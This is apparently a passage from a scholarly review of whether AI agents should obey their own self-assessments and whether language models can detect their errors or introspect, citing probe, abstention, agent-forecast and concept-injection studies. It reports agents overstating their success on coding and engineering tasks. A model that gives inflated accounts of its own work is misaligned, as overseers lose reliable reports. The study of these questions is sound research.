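- It *uses* the information if this affects which conclusions it reaches and which it keeps when someone challenges them.
- The information is *available to self-assessment* if it affects the system's judgments about whether its conclusions are justified.

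Suppose that the hatchery woman's pupils widen slightly whenever she misjudges a chick, with no effect on anything she does. She contains information about her errors but doesn't use it. If her hand also tends to put those chicks back on the table, without her noticing the pattern, she uses the information as well. It is available to her self-assessment only if it makes her doubt her judgment. Lasonen-Aarnio's argument is persuasive about people partly because we assume that any information that helps someone correct herself is also available when she judges herself. Agolli cites experiments suggesting that language models can use information to correct themselves without having it available when they judge themselves.

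### A thousand warnings

In Agolli's main example, an AI agent examines some widely used software and correctly infers that it has a security flaw. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but doesn't identify any error. The agent accepts in its self-assessment that the conclusion is unjustified, but still believes it.

Agolli imagines 1,000 such warnings, of which 900 are accurate. In those 900 cases the agent's conclusion is *ill-founded*, meaning that the agent reached it by unsound reasoning. In the other 100 it is *well-founded*. The agent gains a point for each well-founded conclusion it keeps, loses a point for each ill-founded one it keeps, and scores nothing for a conclusion it drops. If it drops everything it scores 0, and if it keeps everything it scores −800. So an agent with no further information should always defer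 to the warning.

Now suppose that the agent has an internal signal that is present in 95 per cent of the well-founded cases and 5 per cent of the ill-founded ones, and that it keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present. It keeps 95 well-founded conclusions and 45 ill-founded ones, and scores 50. This is the same kind of check as Hana's, with *r* at 0.1, *d* at 0.95 and *f* at 0.05, and it raises the share of well-founded conclusions from 10 per cent to about 68. When nine warnings in ten are accurate, the signal is worth following only if it is more than nine times as likely to appear in a well-founded case as in an ill-founded one, and here it is 19 times as likely.

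The agent can't use this signal to assess itself. Its self-assessment relies on a different cue, such as the result of a fallible check on the disputed inference. Agolli chooses these numbers:

| | Well-founded | Ill-founded |
|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps the conclusion and judges it justified | 38 | 1 |
| Agent keeps it but judges it unjustified | 57 | 44 |
| Agent drops it but judges it justified | 2 | 19 |
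| Agent drops it and judges it unjustified | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment is right in 920 of 1,000 cases. It approves a well-founded conclusion in 40 of them and rejects an ill-founded one in the other 880. Even so, giving it a veto, so that the agent has to drop any conclusion it judges unjustified, would lower the agent's score from 50 to 37. The veto makes a difference only in the second row, because in the fourth row the agent has already dropped the conclusion. In the second row, the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of 101 cases.

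In 836 of the self-assessment's 920 successes, the agent has rejected the conclusion by itself, so the self-assessment isn't needed. The agent and the self-assessment disagree about a kept conclusion only when the signal is present. Because the signal usually indicates sound reasoning, these cases include an unusually high share of the self-assessment's mistakes. To decide whether any checker with a good overall record should overrule someone, we need to know how often it is right when they disagree.

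The self-assessment is still useful. Of the conclusions the agent keeps, 44 of the 101 it judges unjustified (the disputed cases) are ill-founded, compared with 1 of the 39 it judges justified. If verifying a conclusion before reporting it took 0.2 points off the agent's score, verification would be worthwhile for the 101 but not for the 39. Agolli concludes that a negative self-assessment should prompt further scrutiny, but should force the agent to drop a conclusion only if there is evidence that doing so improves results in the disputed cases.

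A conflict between an agent's conclusion and its assessment of that conclusion also doesn't show which is wrong. Agolli describes another agent, which concludes from two ledger entries with the same identifier that a company paid an invoice twice. Identifiers in this ledger aren't unique, so the agent rightly judges its conclusion unjustified, but keeps it anyway. This agent should drop its conclusion, even though its attitudes conflict in the same way as those of the agent that found the security flaw. Training an agent to make its conclusions and self-assessments agree might improve its reasoning, or might just teach it to approve whatever it already believes.

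Agolli acknowledges that the example depends on his assumptions. He chose the distribution of the two cues, how demanding and how accurate verification is, and the rule that the agent judges a conclusion justified when it is more likely than not to be well-founded. He also gives equal weight to keeping a well-founded conclusion and keeping an ill-founded one. If keeping an ill-founded conclusion instead lost the agent two points, it would score 5 without the veto and 36 with it. The veto is better whenever keeping an ill-founded conclusion loses more than about 1.3 times what keeping a well-founded one gains, which must often be the case.

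A reliabilist also has reason to hesitate before calling the 57 sound conclusions justified. The agent keeps them by a process that is right in only 56 per cent of the disputed cases, and Goldman's theory presumably requires more than that. Agolli grants that this figure need not justify outright belief. The conclusions are also unjustified on Goldman's account of defeat, because believing the evaluator is a reliable process that would have led the agent to drop them. The agent's signal can't restore the agent's justification, for the same reason that the curator's remark couldn't restore the visitor's. So the example shows that obeying a good self-assessment can make an agent's conclusions worse overall, but it doesn't show that the conclusions the agent would lose are knowledge.

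It is also an open question whether any existing system is like this. The experiments Agolli cites concern whether a model's answers are correct, but his argument depends on a signal of whether its reasoning was sound. A model can reach a true conclusion by bad reasoning, or a false one by good reasoning from misleading information. He says no study has yet measured a signal of soundness, or shown that one guides which conclusions a model keeps after a credible warning while remaining unavailable to the model's self-assessment. He proposes testing this by giving models investigations whose soundness the researchers already know, and separately varying whether a warning is correct, how reliable its source has been, and how forcefully the source expresses it.

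## Whether language models can tell when their answers are wrong

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in one layer after another, and ends with a probability for every token that could come next. It then adds one of the likelier tokens and repeats the process. Researchers look for signs of error in the probabilities, the activations and the model's written statements about how sure it is. If the model gave "Hartford" a probability of only 0.4, for example, it gave substantial probability to other tokens. Researchers can also train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether the answer is right.

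These signals may disagree, so it helps to distinguish, as Agolli does, between what a model contains, what it uses and what is available to it when it assesses itself.

### What a probe can find

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, asked four small open models questions from ten datasets, marked each answer right or wrong, and trained probes to predict the marks from the models' activations. The probes worked best on activations at the words that gave the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table gives AUROC scores for one of the models, Mistral-7B-Instruct. The pronoun questions ask whom a pronoun refers to.

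| Method of detecting errors | Trivia | Pronouns | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Lowest score the model gave to any token of the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true (exact-answer version) | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true (ordinary version) | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

On trivia, the probe ranked a right answer above a wrong one 85 per cent of the time. The model's own verdict did so 74 per cent of the time in its better version and 66 per cent in its ordinary one. On pronouns, the verdict was worse than chance: it ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not.

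The comparison between the probe and the model's own verdict isn't quite even, because the researchers trained the probe on answers they had already marked, but nobody trained the model to give the verdict. The probe is like an observer who has learned to spot the hatchery woman's mistakes by watching her pupils, a skill that doesn't help her spot them herself.

When Orgad and colleagues tested a probe on a different dataset from the one they had trained it on, it rarely did better than the model's token probabilities. The exceptions were mostly between similar tasks, such as two sets of factual questions. So a probe that finds errors in trivia has probably learned to recognize failed recall in the activations rather than falsehood in general. A probe on the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, scored 0.76 on trivia, so part of what a probe learns isn't about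 the answer.

The researchers also asked each trivia question 30 times. For some questions the model gave more than ten different answers, and for others it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Probes distinguished the questions with scattered answers from all the rest quite well, scoring 0.84 to 0.90 across the four models. They were much worse at picking out the questions with a repeated wrong answer, scoring 0.59 to 0.67. These repeated errors are most like the hatchery woman's, since nothing in the model's behaviour marks them as doubtful.

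### Confidence that affects what a model does

A person who is unsure of her answer is more likely to change it when someone disagrees. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested whether this is true of language models, mainly using Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google. The model chose between two latitudes for a city. The researchers then told it that another model, with a stated accuracy, had chosen the other latitude, although no such model existed. In the version described here, Gemma could not see its first answer. The researchers measured its confidence by the probability it had given to its first choice, rescaled to match how often such choices were right.

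The model nearly always switched answers when its confidence was below a certain threshold, and abruptly stopped switching above it. But the threshold was wrong. With only two options, a reasoner should defer to a dissenting adviser when the adviser is more likely to be right than she is, so the threshold should equal the adviser's accuracy.

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence below which switching makes sense | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
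|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The first row is the most informative, because an adviser who is right half the time on a two-way question is no better than chance. Even with this adviser, Gemma usually gave up answers in which its confidence was 0.7.

Showing the model its first answer had the opposite effect. Across all the kinds of advice, it changed 13.1 per cent of its answers when it could see them and 32.5 per cent when it couldn't. Its confidence also rose when it saw its answer, although it had learned nothing new, as Roxanne's did when she checked her petrol gauge against itself. The model wasn't simply copying the answer it saw. When the researchers asked it the easy question of which of two numbers was even, and replaced its answer with the wrong one, it corrected the answer about three times in four.

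A second set of experiments studied *abstention*, or declining to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. It had to answer every question and got 637 right. Its token probabilities predicted its errors well, with an AUROC of 0.90 on similar questions. The researchers then asked the same questions again with an added option to abstain, and the model abstained 566 times. It was more likely to abstain on questions where its confidence had been lower the first time, and confidence predicted abstention far better than the difficulty or subject of the question did.

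That is evidence that the model uses its confidence, but not well. Of the 434 questions it still answered, it got 300 right, or 69 per cent, compared with 64 per cent when it answered everything. Assuming the answers it still gave were unchanged, as most were, it dropped 229 of its 363 errors and 337 of its 637 right answers. In terms of the earlier formula for an error check, it flagged 63 per cent of the false answers and 53 per cent of the true ones. Yet if the AUROC of 0.90 held for these questions and the model had dropped the 566 answers with the lowest confidence, at least 81 per cent of the remaining answers would have been right.

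The prompt's wording may explain some of this. It included a warning that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", but every question had one. The model may have been responding to this misleading warning as well as to its own uncertainty.

To show that confidence causes abstention, the researchers altered the activations of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activations over 25 high-confidence questions, subtracted the average over 25 low-confidence ones, and added the resulting pattern while the model worked on new questions. At full strength this cut abstention to 7.0 per cent, and the reverse pattern raised it to 66.5 per cent. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the researchers counted a question as high-confidence when the probability of the best answer was well above that of abstaining. The pattern may therefore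 partly encode a tendency to abstain, and changing that tendency would naturally change how often the model abstains.

### Confidence that models state

Work on what models report about their own answers usually starts from a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues. They introduced the method used in the last two rows of the first table, which is to show a model its own answer and read off the probability it gives to "true". According to Orgad and colleagues, the paper found that models were fairly well *calibrated* at this, meaning that roughly 80 per cent of the answers given a probability of 80 per cent were right.

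Detecting errors, which AUROC measures, is different from calibration. The hatchery woman would be perfectly calibrated if she gave every judgment a 98 per cent chance of being right, but those estimates wouldn't help her tell which judgments were wrong.

A model could also state its confidence accurately and then not act on it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that they would gain one point for a right answer, lose a stated number of points for a wrong one, and score zero for abstaining. If the penalty is 10 points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If the penalty is 100 points, the chance has to be above 99 per cent. The models answered nearly everything at every penalty, even when prompted to use their confidence to decide.

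The researchers then overruled the models, allowing an answer only when the stated confidence was high enough for the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, this improved the scores of all ten models in the comparison. From this they infer that the models had useful information about their uncertainty and failed to act on it. But even with the rule in place, all ten scored below zero when penalties were high, so they would have done better never to answer at all. Gemini 3 Flash gave an average confidence of 89 per cent on this exam, and its stated confidence missed the true share of right answers by about 50 percentage points on average. For GPT-5-mini the gap was 58 points. The models failed to act on their stated confidence, but on the hardest questions it wasn't worth very much. (Newer models have since replaced all of these.)

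This seems to conflict with the 2026 experiments of Kumaran and colleagues, who found that stated confidence predicted abstention in all four models they analysed. They excluded a fifth model, from the Llama family, because it abstained on only 4 per cent of questions. They also told models to abstain below a stated level of confidence, so the models did not have to work out a threshold from a penalty. Even then, the wording used for GPT-4o had no clear effect on Gemma 3 27B, so they generated 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention when the threshold was 100 per cent.

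Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separates the effect of wording from that of the threshold. He tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions, under a rule that made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above a stated threshold. With the threshold at 75 per cent, the models abstained on an average of 20 per cent of questions. Adding one line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent should have made them abstain more, but the rate fell slightly, by less than one percentage point.

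Moon then removed the need for self-knowledge. He showed the models an answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether they should give it or abstain, so they only had to compare that probability with a threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.037. These models would therefore have broken the rule however well they could detect their errors. How often a model abstains is thus weak evidence about whether it has any sign of its mistakes.

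Larger models do somewhat better. Moon reports that Adam Kalai and colleagues tested four frontier models with the same kind of rule in 2026, and that all four abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75 and 90 per cent, they too scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

### Forecasting success on longer tasks

Developers now use models as *agents*, which work through a task in many steps by searching files, writing code and running tests. An agent has much more evidence to judge from than a model answering a trivia question, because it can review the work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 programming tasks to three models that were leading at the start of 2026 but have since been superseded. For each task, a fresh copy of the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the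 work began or after reading the finished code. In a third version, the copy had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| | Tasks solved | Average forecast, after | AUROC, before | AUROC, after | AUROC, after hunting for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

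All three forecast success rates at least twice their actual ones, and their forecasts barely separated the successes from the failures. Seeing the finished code seemed to make them slightly worse at telling the two apart, perhaps because plausible-looking code raised their confidence, but with 100 tasks the differences could easily be due to chance.

Forecasts during the work were no more useful. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through to 17 per cent at the three-quarter mark. It fell by 46 points on the tasks that the model went on to solve and by 38 points on the others. Such doubts are no better at indicating errors than the doubts of Vicki, the demon's victim.

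The bug hunt again improved GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration without detecting more errors, because it lowered the forecasts by about the same amount whether or not the code worked. Mathematically rescaling the original forecasts improved calibration further, cutting the average miscalibration from 42 points to about 1. Anyone with a record of the model's results could do the same, as the hatchery did for the chick sexer. For the other two models, the bug hunt lowered the forecasts more when the code failed, although again the difference could be due to chance.

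Newer agents still overestimate how well they have done. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or making a database faster. Each task allowed between 4 and 18 hours. An agent could test its work on some cases, but its final score depended on hidden ones. Afterwards each model forecast the hidden score from the log of the run. The forecasts were too high by an average of 21 points out of 100.

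The choice of tasks probably exaggerates this overconfidence. The benchmark excludes tasks on which leading agents did well in trials, and that would make even a well-calibrated agent look overconfident. For example, an agent might forecast 60 on every task and average 60, scoring near 80 on half the tasks and near 40 on the rest. If a benchmark kept only the low-scoring half, the agent would seem to overestimate itself by about 20 points. But the agents also had better evidence than they used. On the 21 tasks where the researchers could compare the two, the agents scored 18 points higher on the cases they could test than on the hidden ones. An agent that used its own test score as its forecast would therefore have been off by about 18 points, slightly less than the agents actually were.

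The test scores were a better guide to which attempt was best. Each model tried every task eight times. Choosing the best attempt by the hidden scores would have raised the averages of the seven strongest models by 14 to 18 points, and choosing by the agent's own test scores achieved about half of that gain. A test is a second source of evidence, like Roxanne's dipstick, and can expose mistakes that rereading the work would miss. But the agent decides what else to test, so its tests may well leave out the same conditions it overlooked in its design.

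Errors in long tasks also tend to show up late. *Last Step Matters* (August 2026), a study of five models doing research on the web, reports that measures of uncertainty predicted failure only weakly until a run was 80 to 90 per cent complete, and then improved sharply. By that point, most of the work in a failed run has already been done.

Agents sometimes underrate themselves. In *AgentTime* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 forecast how long they would take over 222 tasks. People usually underestimate this, but all three models gave a median forecast of 15 minutes, while their median times were 6, 10 and 13 minutes respectively. Avoiding confident errors also isn't enough to make a model a good forecaster. In *FutureSim* (2026), models predicted world events as the news came in. GLM 5.1 gave more than 50 per cent confidence to only 3.7 per cent of its wrong answers,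 the lowest rate of any model tested, but it still forecast poorly because it revised its predictions less often than the others did.

### Whether this is self-knowledge

A model that can predict its own errors may be drawing on information that only it has, or it may just be recognising hard questions. One way to find out is to test whether a different model can predict the same errors equally well.

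In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained two older models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict whether Llama would answer exam questions correctly, without seeing its answers. Llama's predictions were 77.6 per cent accurate and Qwen's were 78.2 per cent accurate. When the models could see the answers they were judging, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers, apparently because it knew the correct answer more often.

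The two models could have tied in the first test because neither had learned to pick out any errors. Llama gets about 78 per cent of these questions right, so a predictor that labelled every answer "right" would have scored about 78 per cent too.

In a further, more convincing experiment, the researchers trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on a record of which questions eight different models had got right and wrong. It then judged answers from Llama3.1-8B with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.86 when they trained it on that model's record alone. For Gemma3-27B the scores were 0.87 and 0.81. Knowing how models generally go wrong was more useful than knowing only how the model in question does. Nisbett and Wilson similarly argued that people explain their own judgments largely from general theories about what causes such judgments, rather than from introspection.

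This doesn't show that models can't detect their errors. A chick sexer who hesitates over every oddly shaped chick may catch many of her mistakes, even if anyone watching could have told her which chicks were odd. She would then be detecting her errors without privileged access. That should satisfy a critic who thinks knowledge requires error detection, unless he also thinks the detection requires privileged access.

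Models may also have some privileged information about whether their answers will be correct. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations as it read the question or another model's. They used three small models that are no longer new, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On the full sets of questions, probes on a model's own activations did little or no better than probes on another model's.

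The researchers suspected that agreement between the models was masking a difference. On factual questions, any two of the models were both right or both wrong about 80 per cent of the time. If a probe on Llama's activations detected only whether *Llama* would get a question right, it would still predict Qwen's result correctly on 800 of 1,000 questions, despite having no information about Qwen in particular. It would be wrong on the other 200, where only one of the two models was right. So the researchers looked separately at the questions on which the models differed in this way.

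On those questions, probes on a model's own activations did better by about 5 per cent for all three models on all three sets of factual questions, but had no advantage in mathematics. The comparison puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because anything it has learned about the other model's success now leads it to wrong predictions. But that could happen only if the activations held information specific to one model, which is what the researchers were trying to establish.

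A difference between facts and mathematics makes sense. Whether a model can recall an actor's birthplace depends on what it retained from training, which another model can't tell from the question, whereas the difficulty of an equation can largely be judged from the equation itself. The advantage for facts also grew in the later layers, as one would expect if it came from the model retrieving, or failing to retrieve, a particular memory.

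Even for facts, all the probes did much worse on the disputed questions than on the full sets, so the privileged information adds only a little to a weak signal. The researchers also extracted this information with a probe and did not ask the models anything about themselves. A model could have the information in its activations and still judge its own answers no better than another model would.

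## Whether language models can report their internal states

A language model can give a fluent answer when asked what is going on inside it, but it may just be imitating the many descriptions in its training text of people examining their own minds. To check such an answer, researchers need a case where they already know something about the model's activations. They also have to decide what counts as introspection, which is the source of much of the disagreement about their results.

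### Four criteria and an outsider

Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, proposed a "lightweight" definition under which a model introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states and that state helped cause the description. Their example was *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. A model wrote a sentence about elephants, considered how creative the sentence was, and correctly reported whether its temperature was high or low.

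Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too easy to meet. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. Her report of whether she has a fever will be accurate and caused by the state of her body, but nobody would call this introspection. Song and colleagues propose that a model introspects only if its way of finding out about its internal states is more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. A model can meet this condition and still make some mistakes about its internal states.

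They then asked four models to write factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. For sentences written at clearly high or low settings, the models' reports were no better than chance, and no better than other models' guesses from the same text. Because the reports aren't accurate, they don't meet the lightweight definition either.

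Temperature is an awkward test, though, because the activations contain no direct record of it. The software applies it after the network has computed its probabilities. A model could still infer the temperature from how often the chosen tokens were ones it had given a low probability. It has better information about that than an outsider does, but these models apparently didn't use that information.

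Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, uses four criteria. He works at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models.

- *Accuracy*: the model's description of its state is true.
- *Grounding*: the description depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a language model only because its training taught it to is accurate, but its description isn't grounded.
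- *Internality*: the state affects the description without going through the model's own output. A model that reads back several strange paragraphs and concludes that something is wrong with it fails this criterion.
- *Metacognitive representation*: the model registers the state as a state of its own, and doesn't just turn it into words. Suppose researchers make a model more likely to say "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then add "love" only because that has become the likeliest word.

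Lindsey says he has no direct evidence that models meet the last criterion. He tests for it indirectly by asking the model whether it notices an unexpected thought, since a tendency to say "love" would not by itself make the model answer "yes".

### Planting a concept

Lindsey's main method is *concept injection*, which goes as follows:

1. The researchers ask the model to tell them about a word, such as "bread", and record its activations at one layer just before it replies.
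2. They subtract its average activations for many other words, which leaves a pattern associated with bread.
3. In a new conversation, they explain that they can inject "thoughts" into the model and will do so on some trials. They ask whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. On injection trials, they multiply the pattern by a chosen strength and add it to the activations while the model processes the question and replies. On control trials they add nothing.
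5. They count correct detections on the injection trials and false alarms on the control trials.

The prompt is the same on both kinds of trial, so its text can't be used to tell them apart. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the reply was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injection before mentioning that concept. A second model graded the replies.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the models he tested, though newer models have since replaced all of them. With the best injection layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials, and it gave no false alarms in 100 control trials. Suppose it gets 100 trials with an injection and 100 without, and reports an injection only on its 20 successes. All 20 of its "yes" answers are right, but 80 of its 180 "no" answers are wrong. A report of an injection from this model is therefore good evidence that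 there was one, but a denial is only weak evidence that there was none.

After researchers injected "ocean", the model once replied that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm. At high injection strengths, its replies were often garbled or only about the concept. The results also depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When the researchers just asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

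Lindsey stresses that the ability is highly unreliable, that injection is unlike anything that happens in normal use, and that the mechanism may be shallow and specialised. Successful replies also included vivid details about how the thought felt, which he warns the model may have made up.

### Noticing without identifying

Two later studies used open models, whose workings anyone can examine. Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into two of the largest (*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, 2026). Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, mostly studied the smaller Gemma 3 27B (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026). In the table, a range shows the lowest and highest rates across the layers where the researchers injected the pattern.

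| Model | Reports an injection | Also names the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | not given separately | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Macar and colleagues) | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B with refusals suppressed (Macar and colleagues) | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

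The models reported that a concept had been injected much more often than they could name the concept. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect only that something is unusual, and then guess what it is. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial access to the concept, we would instead expect near misses, such as "flour" for "bread".

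Other experiments separated noticing from naming. In one, the researchers put the injected word into the conversation beforehand, as if the model had said it. At the layer where this helped Qwen most, correct naming rose from 6.1 to 23.8 per cent, while the largest gain in detection at any layer was 11.4 percentage points. In another, they stopped the injection just before the reply began. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at later layers. Correct names also tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones, possibly because the continuing injection took time to push the model towards the right word.

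The two groups largely agree about the data on this point. Macar and colleagues also find that detection and naming depend on mostly different parts of the network. They think naming is unsurprising, since adding a pattern for bread makes a model more likely to say "bread". The result is also consistent with Lindsey's definition, because he allows that a model may register only one property of a thought, such as that it is unusual. The model's report would then be introspective but contain very little information.

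### Whether injection just makes models say yes

To test whether an injected pattern simply pushes a model towards "yes", Lindsey injected his patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no". The model did not say "yes" more often.

Lederman and Mahowald used questions closer to the original one and found a bigger problem. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to report an injection into *another* model as into itself, so they concentrated on layers where it rarely reported one in another model. Even there, at one setting, it claimed on 29 per cent of trials to feel as though it had hands, and agreed on 16.3 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the same layers, it reported its own injections more often than it made either of these claims. So a tendency to say "yes" explains some of the reports but apparently not all of them. Because the researchers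 chose layers where this tendency explained less, their result shows only that the effect exists at some layers.

Macar and colleagues reply to the same worry by looking inside the network. If injections worked by pushing the activations in a single "yes" direction, reversing a successful injection should produce a "no". They took pairs of concepts that Gemma often detected and injected the difference between the two patterns, first in one direction and then in the other. In 23.3 per cent of pairs, both directions triggered a report. They traced detection to features in the layers just after the injection, which respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that otherwise make the model answer "no".

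The ability also depends on training. Before Gemma was trained to act as an assistant, it claimed to detect an injection on about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo, could first tell trials with an injection from trials without one after it was trained on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. Training on good answers alone did not produce this ability.

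Macar and colleagues conclude that models can detect more than they normally report, because suppressing Gemma's tendency to refuse requests raised its detection rate for injected concepts from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent. It also increased false alarms, which would matter if injections were rare. In 10,000 conversations with 100 injections, the altered model would catch about 64 of them but raise about 723 false alarms, so only 8 per cent of its reports would be right. The researchers also trained a small addition to the model that raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used in its training, without adding false alarms.

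### Unusual prompts and tampering

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that on every injection trial in Lindsey's design, the model's state is unusual and someone has altered its activations, so the model could be detecting either. To separate these, they added a condition in which they left the activations unaltered but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

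Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on his original two kinds of trial, but they also frequently reported an injection when there was only a strange prompt. This result is weak evidence by itself that the models can't tell tampering from other oddities, since they could report only an injection or nothing, and "nothing" poorly describes a prompt about being obsessed. When the researchers added the option of reporting that someone had manipulated the text, Llama still performed near chance, mostly choosing "injection", and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B also failed. Those failures are better evidence, although a model might also fail because it handles a three-way question badly.

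This part of the dispute is empirical. Claude might succeed where the open models failed, and the researchers think training could probably teach models to make the distinction. But they also argue that success would not show introspection in their sense, which requires a model to represent its states *as* its own. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number gets too large could detect tampering reliably, but they would not call this self-monitoring.

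Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reply that detecting an anomaly is not an alternative to introspection. In their view, a report is introspective if it depends on a change inside the model by an internal route and doesn't just translate that change into words. The two groups could agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether a report is introspective, because they mean different things by "introspection". Singh and colleagues acknowledge that there are other notions, including one on which people know their own minds by the same kind of inference they use about others, and they do not claim that Lindsey had the stronger notion in mind.

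A reliabilist has little reason to insist on the stronger notion. An alarm that went off only when someone had tampered with the model would be much like Armstrong's accurate thermometer. But she should care about the strange prompts, because an alarm that they also set off is a less reliable sign of tampering, whatever we call it.

### Saying where the change is

Zou and colleagues designed a task in which a bare "yes" is not enough. The model sees ten labelled tokens, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model has to give the label of the altered token or answer "none". They score only the first token of the reply, so the model can't get any help from what it has already written. Averaged over six ways of labelling the tokens, three small models gave these results:

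| Model | Right position when there was an injection | "None" when there wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 per cent of the time, so the models have some information about where the change is. The averages are a little high, because the researchers had kept the 300 concepts that the models located best. The results behind them also vary widely. With the digits in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" on only 13 per cent of trials without an injection.

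Two controls are relevant to the alarm example. When the researchers injected random patterns of the same size as the concept patterns, accuracy was below chance, so the models weren't just responding to the size of the disturbance. When they put the concept word in the text instead of injecting its pattern, the models rarely identified its position. This partly answers Singh and colleagues, though a single odd word is a much milder disturbance than a prompt about being obsessed.

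Zou and colleagues also found how the models produce these reports. *Attention heads* are components that carry information from one token's position to another's. One group of heads in the middle layers affects whether the model reports any change, and one or two heads in a later layer help select the position it reports. When the researchers redirected those later heads to a different token, that token's label became the most common answer. This is strong evidence that the reports depend on internal processing rather than lucky guesses, but it doesn't settle whether such a circuit represents the model's state in the sense that Singh and colleagues require.

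In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) examine how hard the task is. At several points in OLMo 3 32B's training, they disturbed the model's processing of one of nine numbered sentences and asked the model which one it was. They also trained a probe to identify the disturbed sentence from the model's activations.

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
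|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Chance is one in nine, or 11.1 per cent. Early in training, therefore, the model contained almost complete information about the location, but its answers reflected none of it. Before any training, the probe already scored 37.2 per cent, because the way the network passes information along means that disturbing one sentence leaves a trace in later activations even when the weights are random.

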